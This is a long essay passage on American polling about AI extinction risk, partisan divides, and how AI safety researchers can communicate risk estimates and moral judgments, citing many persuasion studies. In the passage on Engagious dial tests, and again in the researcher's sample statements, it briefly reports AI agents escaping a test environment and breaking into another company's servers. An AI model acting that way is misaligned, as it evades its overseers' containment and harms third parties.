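The two sides differ most about Trump and least about whether safety matters. They also seem to agree more about the danger, where the gap is 10 points, than about a pause, where it is 14, but with perhaps 700 voters on each side, that difference could easily be chance. Goddard reports that Trump's voters were especially keen to keep a lead over China. So two people who think AI is equally likely to destroy humanity may disagree about a pause because one of them expects China to continue developing AI.

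The size of a gap also depends on which answers the pollster counts. YouGov's figures cover only people who said "very serious". In the Politico poll, the two camps were 10 points apart on whether the risk was at least moderate, but Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that they were evenly split among people who called destruction almost certain. 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, according to the headline of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but only 38% were very concerned. Publishing only the "very" answers could make two parties look far apart when they differ mainly in how strongly they express concern.

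Online polls need extra caution. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, excluded panels that anyone can join. He cites one such poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while a poll with a random sample found 3%. Careless answers distort estimates of rare opinions the most. Some of the 17% who said destruction is almost certain may have answered carelessly, and careless respondents are probably spread across both parties.

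Later polls confirmed the general worry but did not settle how far apart the parties are. A Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters wanted new regulations. At the end of October, Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

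### A gap that changed direction

Partisan polarization requires a gap between the parties that grows over time, so a single poll can't establish it. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to say it did, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. Roser reports that in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults, the figures were 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats.

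The parties have swapped places since 2023 on Pew's question about AI in daily life. The gap between them is growing again, but it is about half as wide as it was then. Because the question is about daily life, someone who answers "more concerned" may be thinking of their job or their children's homework.

The split is clearer on extinction. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

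Like Ruth and Tom, two groups can update identically and still move apart in a poll, so the wider partisan gap doesn't by itself show that conservatives ignored three years of evidence. Suppose people tell YouGov that they are concerned if they put the risk above 10%, and that everyone treats the events of those three years as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Anybody who started between about 3.6% and 10% will now say they are concerned. If 19% of liberals and 5% of conservatives started in that range, concern rises from 42% to 61% among liberals and from 45% to 50% among conservatives, and the gap between them grows from 3 points to 11.

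The actual figure for conservatives was 44%, so this can't be the full explanation. Some of the shortfall may come from people who stopped calling themselves conservative. If 50 of every 100 conservatives were concerned and 10 of those 50 dropped the label, 40 of the remaining 90 would be concerned, or 44%. But that is a lot of people to lose in three years, and it seems more likely that many conservatives gave the warnings little weight or heard reassuring news that offset them.

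### Who is in the White House

The Pew gap closed between 2023 and June 2025, a period that included Trump's return to office in January 2025. The Washington Times (2026) describes another poll, in which the parties viewed AI companies about equally in 2024 but had split by 2026. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a partisan reversal in confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

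This timing suggests that people take cues from their party, but some of the change could be ordinary reasoning. Suppose Ruth is a Democrat who thinks the chance of serious harm from AI is 10% under careful oversight and 20% without it. If a change of president lowers the chance she gives to careful oversight from 70% to 20%, her estimate of serious harm should rise from 13% to 18%. A Republican who trusts the new administration more than the old one should move the other way. Neither has copied a politician's opinion or moralized the issue, though they may be wrong about the administration.

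Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) provides the closest thing to a direct record of a cue. Navigator, a progressive polling project, found that AI's net favourability among Republicans rose from −1 in September to +15 in its poll of October 1–5. In between, Trump held a summit with technology companies, argued that they should regulate themselves, and signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence".

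There are good reasons to doubt that the summit caused the change. If each poll included about 400 Republicans, the true rise could be anywhere from about 3 to 29 points. Opinion among all Americans also rose by 10 points, which is more than Republicans alone could have produced. 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the order. The Republican figure had been +17 in December 2025, so September may have been the exception. Coxon's resignation and many other warnings came in September, and their effect may have faded, as the effects of most political messages do.

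Republicans also hear conflicting cues. Elon Musk, whom they view favourably by a margin of 31 points, endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks China would gain. In *Trump and AI*, 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, but only 28% thought Trump did, and 42% weren't sure whether they approved of his AI policy. If Republicans were simply copying Trump, fewer would put safety first. Many may not know his position yet, so the partisan gap could widen as they learn it.

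Neither party has clearly won voters' trust on AI. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle it. Labow reports that two weeks later, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Navigator found a nine-point Democratic lead, but 44% of people trusted neither party or weren't sure, compared with 20% on immigration.

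### Why AI was slow to divide voters

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why AI hadn't become strongly polarizing. Between October 10 and November 4, 2024, before the parties took clear positions, they ran a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some participants read a statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician. The optimistic version predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic version predicted fewer and worse jobs, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two, and a control group read nothing.

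Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and why, and whether they would sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% would sign one of the petitions. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses | Would sign a petition |
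|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no clear change |

The statements changed people's policy opinions in the expected direction, but none made people more willing to sign a petition. People also tended to move away from their prior beliefs. The optimistic statement reduced the demand for intervention only among pessimists, and the pessimistic one raised concern about jobs mostly among optimists. Among those willing to sign a petition, the optimistic and balanced statements made the balanced petition more popular. Battiston and colleagues conclude that parties looking for a divisive issue had little to gain from AI, especially while nobody knew who would win or lose from it.

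Some of that convergence is arithmetic, since someone who already mentions job losses can't start mentioning them. The effects on opinion had also disappeared when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later. More importantly for AI risk, the statements were about jobs and the economy, not catastrophe, and they came from an invented politician, so participants had no known leader to follow. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that economic arguments about AI don't polarize people by themselves, but weak evidence of what happens when a real president takes a side.

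A later survey suggests that voters' views on AI were already dividing by party. Researchers from five American and Canadian universities questioned 6,000 people, according to a Russian summary, Век's *Искусственный интеллект может стать новым полем политической борьбы* (2026). They found four groups with different beliefs about AI's effect on the economy. Supporters expect it to help workers and lower prices, while sceptics expect companies to replace people to save money. A third group accepts that some jobs will go and wants the government to pay for retraining, and a fourth wants to restrict AI to protect jobs. These beliefs were closely linked to party preference.

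The researchers expect AI to become part of existing arguments about markets, labour and regulation rather than create a new political divide. This is a third explanation for the party gap, besides moral conviction and cues. Someone who has always distrusted big companies can distrust AI companies too without hearing from any politician. But the researchers questioned people only once, so they can't show whether the beliefs came before the party preference or after it. Like Battiston and colleagues, they asked about the economy, and someone who expects AI to create jobs could still think it might kill everyone.

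### The climate precedent

Climate change shows how far a party gap can grow. In the late 1990s, about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats and about four in ten Republicans said so.

Political leaders seem to have caused much of the partisan divide over climate change. Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser surveyed Americans before and after the Clinton administration campaigned for a climate treaty in the autumn of 1997. Opinion as a whole barely changed, but strong Democrats moved towards the administration's view and strong Republicans moved away from it. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula later argued that Republican voters became more sceptical mainly in response to Democratic politicians they saw in the news.

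AI may be following the same course with the parties reversed. Since 2023, worry about extinction has risen among liberals, possibly in reaction to Trump's enthusiasm, and stayed flat among conservatives. But AI is still far less partisan than climate change, since 60% of Trump's voters see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. Voters who want to follow the experts would also find it harder on AI, because AI experts give very different estimates of existential risk, whereas climate scientists largely agreed on the main facts while the public was splitting.

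### What would separate moralizing from cue-taking

None of these polls reports how strongly people moralize AI, so they can't show whether moral conviction divides the parties. A study that measured moral conviction and probability estimates could show this if it also recorded participants' party affiliation and used evidence that party leaders disagree about.

Suppose everyone starts by putting the chance of serious harm from AI at 20%. A solid report then finds AI agents safer than expected, which should lower a careful reader's estimate to 10%. Republican leaders praise the report and Democratic leaders dismiss it. People who discount the report lower their estimate only to 18%. Who ends up at 10% and who at 18% would depend on whether people divide by party or by something else.

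| Group | If people follow party cues | If moral conviction makes people discount evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who strongly moralize AI's dangers | 18% | 18% |
| Other Democrats | 18% | 10% |
| Republicans who strongly moralize AI's dangers | 10% | 18% |
| Other Republicans | 10% | 10% |

The two middle rows distinguish the explanations. If moralizing is responsible, Republicans with strong convictions will resist the report even though their leaders praise it, and Democrats without strong convictions will accept it even though their leaders don't. An ordinary poll would not show this pattern because it reports only each party's average. If 40% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans had strong convictions, the party averages would differ by 8 points under cue-taking but by only 1.6 under moralizing. A large party gap is therefore hard to explain by moral conviction alone, unless strong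 conviction is much more common in one party than the other.

People probably follow both party cues and their own moral convictions, and cues can also create convictions. If a party's leaders spend a year calling AI companies wicked, some of their voters will come to see the issue in moral terms. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to measure conviction before the leaders speak. They would also have to ask about markets and big companies, so that they didn't mistake an older political outlook for either one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) already repeats its AI questions and breaks down the answers by party. It surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, and adding moral conviction questions to such a series would be cheap.

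Some indirect evidence suggests that strong convictions about extinction were rare in mid-2026. People who moralize an issue are usually more politically active about it. However, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. The poll ended on June 3, before the incidents and resignations of that summer and autumn. Some people may also have left AI out because they thought nobody could do anything about it.

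The 44% of Trump's voters who want a pause are probably the most useful people to question now. Trump opposes slowing down, so they either haven't heard his position or have rejected it. If those who know it and still want a pause turn out to have unusually strong moral convictions, then moral conviction is helping them resist a party cue, at least on policy.

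## How safety researchers can state risks and moral judgments

A safety researcher who speaks in public may want people to know how large a risk is or to do something about it, and the same words don't always serve both aims. Philip Trippenbach and his co-authors, who study how to mobilize people, recommend in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners tell stories of harm that has already happened, such as a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. They rely on the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. They want AI to rise on the political agenda, and they think such stories matter for that purpose "regardless of how common they may be".

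A researcher who wants to inform people can't take that attitude. If a harm affects one user in a million, and a moving story leaves readers guessing one in a thousand, the story has made them less accurate even if every word is true. She could give the rate along with the story, though that would probably make it less moving.

Researchers can inform people about AI risk and still discuss values. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) found that Americans wanted slightly more of the debate on AI policy to be about science (57%) than about the public's values (42%).

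### What the message tests measured

In October 2025, Trippenbach and his co-authors tested 18 short messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. They work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to engage the public on AI risk. Each participant saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall.

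Such scores are relative. A message could rank last even if 30% of people would sign a petition after reading it and 34% would after reading the strongest one. The test also recorded which messages people found compelling, not what they did after reading them. In a climate study described in LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* (2026), people said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but a test on 350,000 people found that urgent ones worked better.

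A British trial came closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, had 3,467 adults read about harms from AI in March 2026 and measured their willingness to act. On the group's index of willingness, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the scores don't mean that reading about environmental harms led to seven times as many signatures as reading about extinction.

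Social Change Lab had sought $52,750 for this kind of research on the crowdfunding site Manifund. Its proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the group's funders over the previous 12 months. That doesn't show who paid for the trial, and the group published its analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to steer the result.

Jobs ranked differently in the two tests, but extinction came last in both, even though different teams ran them with different methods in different countries. That is decent evidence that warning about extinction was a poor way to mobilize people up to the spring of 2026. Both tests came before Coxon's resignation and the polls of September 2026, so the ranking may have changed since.

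Neither test measured how likely people thought extinction was. A message can inform people without mobilizing them, and the headlines and the Harvard talk about extinction did raise people's estimates.

The research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show how they react to each passage. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), describes two rounds with conservative and liberal men and women. In July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, participants heard instead how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect and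 says many participants were horrified.

The listeners may have weighed the evidence sensibly, since a real break-in is much stronger evidence of danger than a warning from somebody who profits from making AI seem powerful. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script, for instance by acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction and by replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. The write-up doesn't name a client or give the number of participants, so its results are better treated as ideas to test than as findings.

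Researchers at the University of Maryland, Texas Tech and Stony Brook tested another common tactic, telling people that scientists agree. Their two experiments, in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), measured support for AI research, not beliefs about risk. The messages raised support indirectly, by leading people to think that more scientists agreed, which made them more hopeful and more favourable to AI.

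A safety researcher couldn't honestly use this tactic for extinction risk, because experts' estimates of it differ so widely. She could say that many experts take the risk seriously, but she would also have to say that they disagree about its size.

### Moral and practical arguments against a technology

Three experiments by Kodapanakkal and colleagues are the best evidence on what moral arguments add. In the first two, Americans gave their opinion of a technology and, a week later, read one of several messages about it. Moral messages against crime-surveillance technology argued that it harms people or violates their liberty, and the moral message against hiring algorithms called them biased and immoral. Non-moral messages argued that the technologies were costly and inefficient. A control group read only a neutral description.

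The third experiment, on hiring algorithms, had 1,015 participants and a single session. Each figure in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen person who read a message would score higher than a randomly chosen person who read the neutral description. A figure of 50% means the message had no effect.

| Outcome | Moral message | Non-moral message |
|---|---|---|
| More opposed to the algorithm | 71% | 68% |
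| Stronger moral conviction | 65% | 44% |
| Less willing to compromise in a game for money | 55% | 52% |

The two messages were about equally effective at turning people against the algorithm, but they had opposite effects on moral conviction. The game paired each participant with someone who held the opposite view. Each chose one of six policies, from full use of the algorithm to none, and they reached a deal only if they chose the same one. Participants who read the moral message conceded slightly less to their opponents. The non-moral message's effect on compromise was small enough that it could be due to chance.

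Kodapanakkal and colleagues also asked whether the technology would be risky for people, the closest they came to measuring a factual belief. Both the moral and non-moral messages raised ratings of this risk. Readers of the non-moral message also became more certain of their position, so practical arguments can harden opinions too.

The two messages in these experiments made different arguments, one about harm and unfairness and the other about money. The results therefore don't show what happens when the facts stay the same and only the wording changes, which is an important limitation for AI risk. Words like "harm" and "misuse" marked the moral messages, and it is hard to describe a dangerous AI system without them. A researcher who calmly reports that an AI agent could kill somebody may therefore moralize the issue for her listeners without intending to.

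Moral arguments also suit some audiences better than others. Luttrell, Philipp-Muller and Petty (2019), in *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages*, found that moral arguments against people's opinions work better than practical ones if those people already see the issue as moral, and worse if they don't. For example, people who recycled on moral grounds were more open to the argument that recycling can be harmful and immoral. Luttrell and Togans (2021) point out that moralized opinions are still harder to change in general.

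If the same holds for AI, someone who wants Omar to accept tests on public websites should argue that skipping them would be wrong, because untested agents would hurt more people later. Ruth would probably respond better to a practical argument. The general public is probably closer to Ruth, since almost half of the respondents in the Wisconsin survey disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits.

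Moral reframing means matching a moral argument to the listener's own values. In a 2015 paper, the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer made American conservatives more favourable to same-sex marriage by describing same-sex couples as proud and patriotic Americans. An AI campaigner could similarly tell conservatives that distant companies shouldn't override the wishes of local communities.

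However, moral reframing did worse than a plain instruction to persuade in the large British experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. *Framing Morality*, a systematic review of experiments on moral appeals, concludes that their effects depend on the audience and the issue. Some studies found that non-moral appeals did as well or better, and some found that moral ones backfired among people who knew little about the subject or opposed the message. Reframing also gives people a new reason for a stance without telling them how likely any outcome is. A researcher who appeals to values she doesn't share may look manipulative if her audience finds out.

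In a mainly theoretical 2015 argument, Susanne Täuber and colleagues described a related danger for climate messages. Telling people that climate change is a moral issue can motivate them, but it also implies that those who have done little are bad people, and they may defend themselves by dismissing the message. The same could happen with AI, because many of the people safety researchers address use chatbots every day, and some build AI systems for a living.

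### Whether speaking out costs scientists their credibility

Researchers often worry that people will stop trusting their facts if they express moral or political views. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues tested this on more than 1,200 American adults, who read a biography and one Facebook post by an invented climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson. *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, an article in The Conversation by one of the researchers, reports that Wilson seemed about as credible when he called for action on climate change as when he described new evidence. He also kept his credibility when he argued for cutting emissions from coal plants, and lost some only when he argued for building more nuclear power stations.

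Participants saw only a post promoting an interview, and Dr. Wilson never said anything openly partisan. When the study came out in 2017, the climate scientist Simon Donner warned that its results were not a "green light" to say anything without thinking about the consequences (*Public may be more accepting of advocacy*, 2017).

Later studies have had mixed results on whether speaking out helps or hurts a scientist's credibility. van Sebille (2026) showed almost 1,000 Dutch people a text by a climate scientist in either a neutral or an advocating tone. The advocating scientist seemed more credible overall, mainly because people thought the scientist cared more about society. But in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) found that 491 participants rated a scientist who went to rallies as slightly less competent and more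 hypocritical than one who gave public lectures, though no less persuasive. In their second study, of 636 people, a scientist's civil disobedience also lowered trust in the scientist's whole field.

The wording of the first study may explain some of the negative reaction. The scientist who went to rallies also said that their research matched their politics and that they saw no "strong divide" between the two. Participants may have objected to this admission of mixing facts with politics rather than to the rallies. If so, they might react less negatively to a researcher who keeps facts and politics separate.

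Scientists seem to lose more trust when they prescribe a particular measure than when they express concern. Dr. Wilson lost credibility for recommending nuclear power, a specific and disputed proposal. Thürmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which scientists gained credibility when they suggested education campaigns in opinion pieces, but not when they also recommended regulation. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* cites another experiment, in which people trusted climate scientists less after reading that behaviour or policy had to change.

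Endorsing a politician is worse. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in 2020, and *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* found that telling people about the endorsement reduced Donald Trump's supporters' trust in the journal and in scientists generally, with little or no gain in trust among Biden's supporters. An AI researcher who blames one party could lose the people in that party who now agree with her.

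Ordinary advocacy probably reduces a researcher's credibility much less than that. Four independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, raise Ruth's probability from 10% to 90%. If a moral remark made her trust the researcher slightly less and lowered each ratio to 2.8, she would still reach 87%. A small loss of credibility hardly affects updating unless it is concentrated among people who were already suspicious.

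The benefits may also be small. In *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025), 2,856 Americans read about a protest against oil and gas drilling. They found a scientist who joined the protest as credible as one who only endorsed it, but reading about either scientist made them no more likely to oppose the drilling than reading a version that mentioned no scientist. The study didn't include a scientist who neither joined nor endorsed the protest, so it can't show whether supporting a protest reduces a scientist's credibility.

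Nearly all of this evidence is about climate science. *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts* reports lower public trust in AI scientists, and many AI safety researchers work for the companies whose products they assess. AI safety researchers may therefore have less trust to lose, or the public may withdraw it more quickly.

### One claim written three ways

Suppose a safety researcher called Hana wants to tell the public about the danger of testing AI agents on the open internet. She could give a bare estimate:

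"I think there is about a 10% chance that an AI agent under test will seriously injure somebody outside its company within five years. My main reason is that agents have already broken into another company's servers. If careful monitoring found no more escapes over the next year, I would lower my estimate to about 5%."

The findings on persuasion mostly favour this version. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment with nearly 77,000 people, facts and evidence moved opinion more than any other strategy. That is strong evidence, though it is about political issues and not estimates of AI risk. This version's last sentence also lets people check later whether Hana updated as she said she would.

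A fact-based strategy would probably do less to make people act. In the petition experiments, it got fewer signatures than most others. Soares thinks, based on his own conversations, that a flat tone can make the speaker seem unworried.

In a second version, Hana adds a moral judgment and marks it as one:

"That is my estimate. You can accept it and still reject the moral judgment that follows. I think it is wrong to test agents on websites without the owners' consent, even if the chance of injury is zero."

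The last clause makes clear that no evidence about injuries will change this judgment, so listeners can disagree with Hana about consent without disputing the 10%. If her objection did depend on the danger, she could say at what probability she would drop it. A listener who works for an AI company and thinks the tests are justified can still learn from her estimate.

Van Sebille's and Kotcher's results suggest that adding a judgment like this would do little harm to Hana's credibility and might improve it. The evidence is moderate, because it comes from climate science and the studies conflict. It is less clear whether marking the judgment works as intended. Liu and Ditto's moral essays on the death penalty changed readers' factual beliefs, and some of Hana's listeners might likewise raise their estimate of the danger because she called the tests wrong. Reporters might also quote the judgment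 without the estimate.

The third version is an accusation:

"AI companies are gambling with strangers' lives. They turn half-tested agents loose on the public, and sooner or later they will kill somebody."

Many people would probably agree with a moral criticism of AI. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a statement accusing AI of helping to install "a rich and powerful elite" had one of the two highest levels of net agreement among the statements shown to American voters. Only 32% agreed with Marc Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31% disagreed. But agreement doesn't show that a statement changed anyone's mind, since many of these voters may already have resented elites.

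Kodapanakkal and colleagues' results suggest that the accusation would persuade about as well as a practical argument, but would also strengthen moral conviction and make people slightly less willing to compromise. The effect on conviction appeared in all three experiments, so it is fairly solid. Only one experiment measured willingness to compromise, and the effect was small. Moral messages also made people angrier and more disgusted. Those messages mainly criticized a technology, and an attack on the people who build it might have stronger effects in both directions.

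The accusation is the worst of the three for updating because it contains no probability. "Sooner or later" could mean that Hana expects a death within a year or within a century. The accusation also hides a factual claim in the word "half-tested". Somebody who knows that the company tested its agents for months will see that the claim is wrong and may reject the rest, including the true part about the break-in.

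Nobody seems to have compared three such versions directly. An experiment would need roughly 600 readers per version to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the one on compromise. It should ask readers for their probability estimates as well as their opinion of AI companies, since the accusation might change only their opinion.

### What each kind of advice costs

Most of the evidence on persuasion supports advising researchers to stay factual, as Inzlicht's view of moralizing implies they should. But fewer people may act if researchers follow this advice, and the moral questions remain. Someone has to decide whether a 10% risk to strangers is acceptable, and if informed people won't discuss it, less informed people will. *What is the role of scientists in meeting the environmental challenges* warns that people trust scientists less when they mix up research and advocacy,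 but also that scientists who stay silent about threats they consider extreme may lose just as much credibility.

Soares and Bengio recommend speaking with moral urgency. If they are right about the danger, they may need listeners who refuse to compromise, and Kodapanakkal and colleagues acknowledge that moralizing can benefit a persuader whose side is right. But if half of an audience would have accepted a compromise, an effect as large as the one in the game would lower that share to about 44%, which could defeat a bill that both sides would otherwise have passed. Urgency is also riskier when the speaker is wrong, because the people she has convinced will be harder to dissuade.

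Others recommend starting with harms that people can already see. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that got more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The comparison isn't quite fair, because signing a petition takes much less time than marching. But the post also reports that more than 800 American community groups are organising against data centres, which suggests that local harms can mobilize people on a scale that extinction risk hasn't. A researcher quoted in AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* likewise wants campaigners to present AI as something that affects people's material lives.

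The main drawback is that people may act on something other than the risk the researcher cares about most. A town that blocks a data centre over its water use has not made any AI agent safer, and the company may build elsewhere. The post's author expects people who become interested through a local harm to learn about the larger risks later. That is a guess, though Engagious had some success with a script that began with jobs and children and moved on to catastrophe.

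If Hana's main worry is extinction and she talks only about jobs, she will also mislead listeners about what she thinks, and they may trust her less when they find out. She can avoid this by saying at the start that jobs are not her biggest concern.

Whether a message works also depends on its audience. The same post says that a team of three at ControlAI, a campaign group, persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to support AI safety measures by talking about extinction. Legislators have staff, and their job includes thinking about unlikely disasters, so a message that fails to move the public may still persuade them.

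In Engagious's first round, participants supported the six policies it tested, such as government safety tests and a way to switch off AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who only wants those policies may not need to change anyone's estimate of extinction risk. A long pause in building more capable AI is much harder to justify by pointing to water use or lost jobs, so people who want one still have to argue about how likely a catastrophe is.
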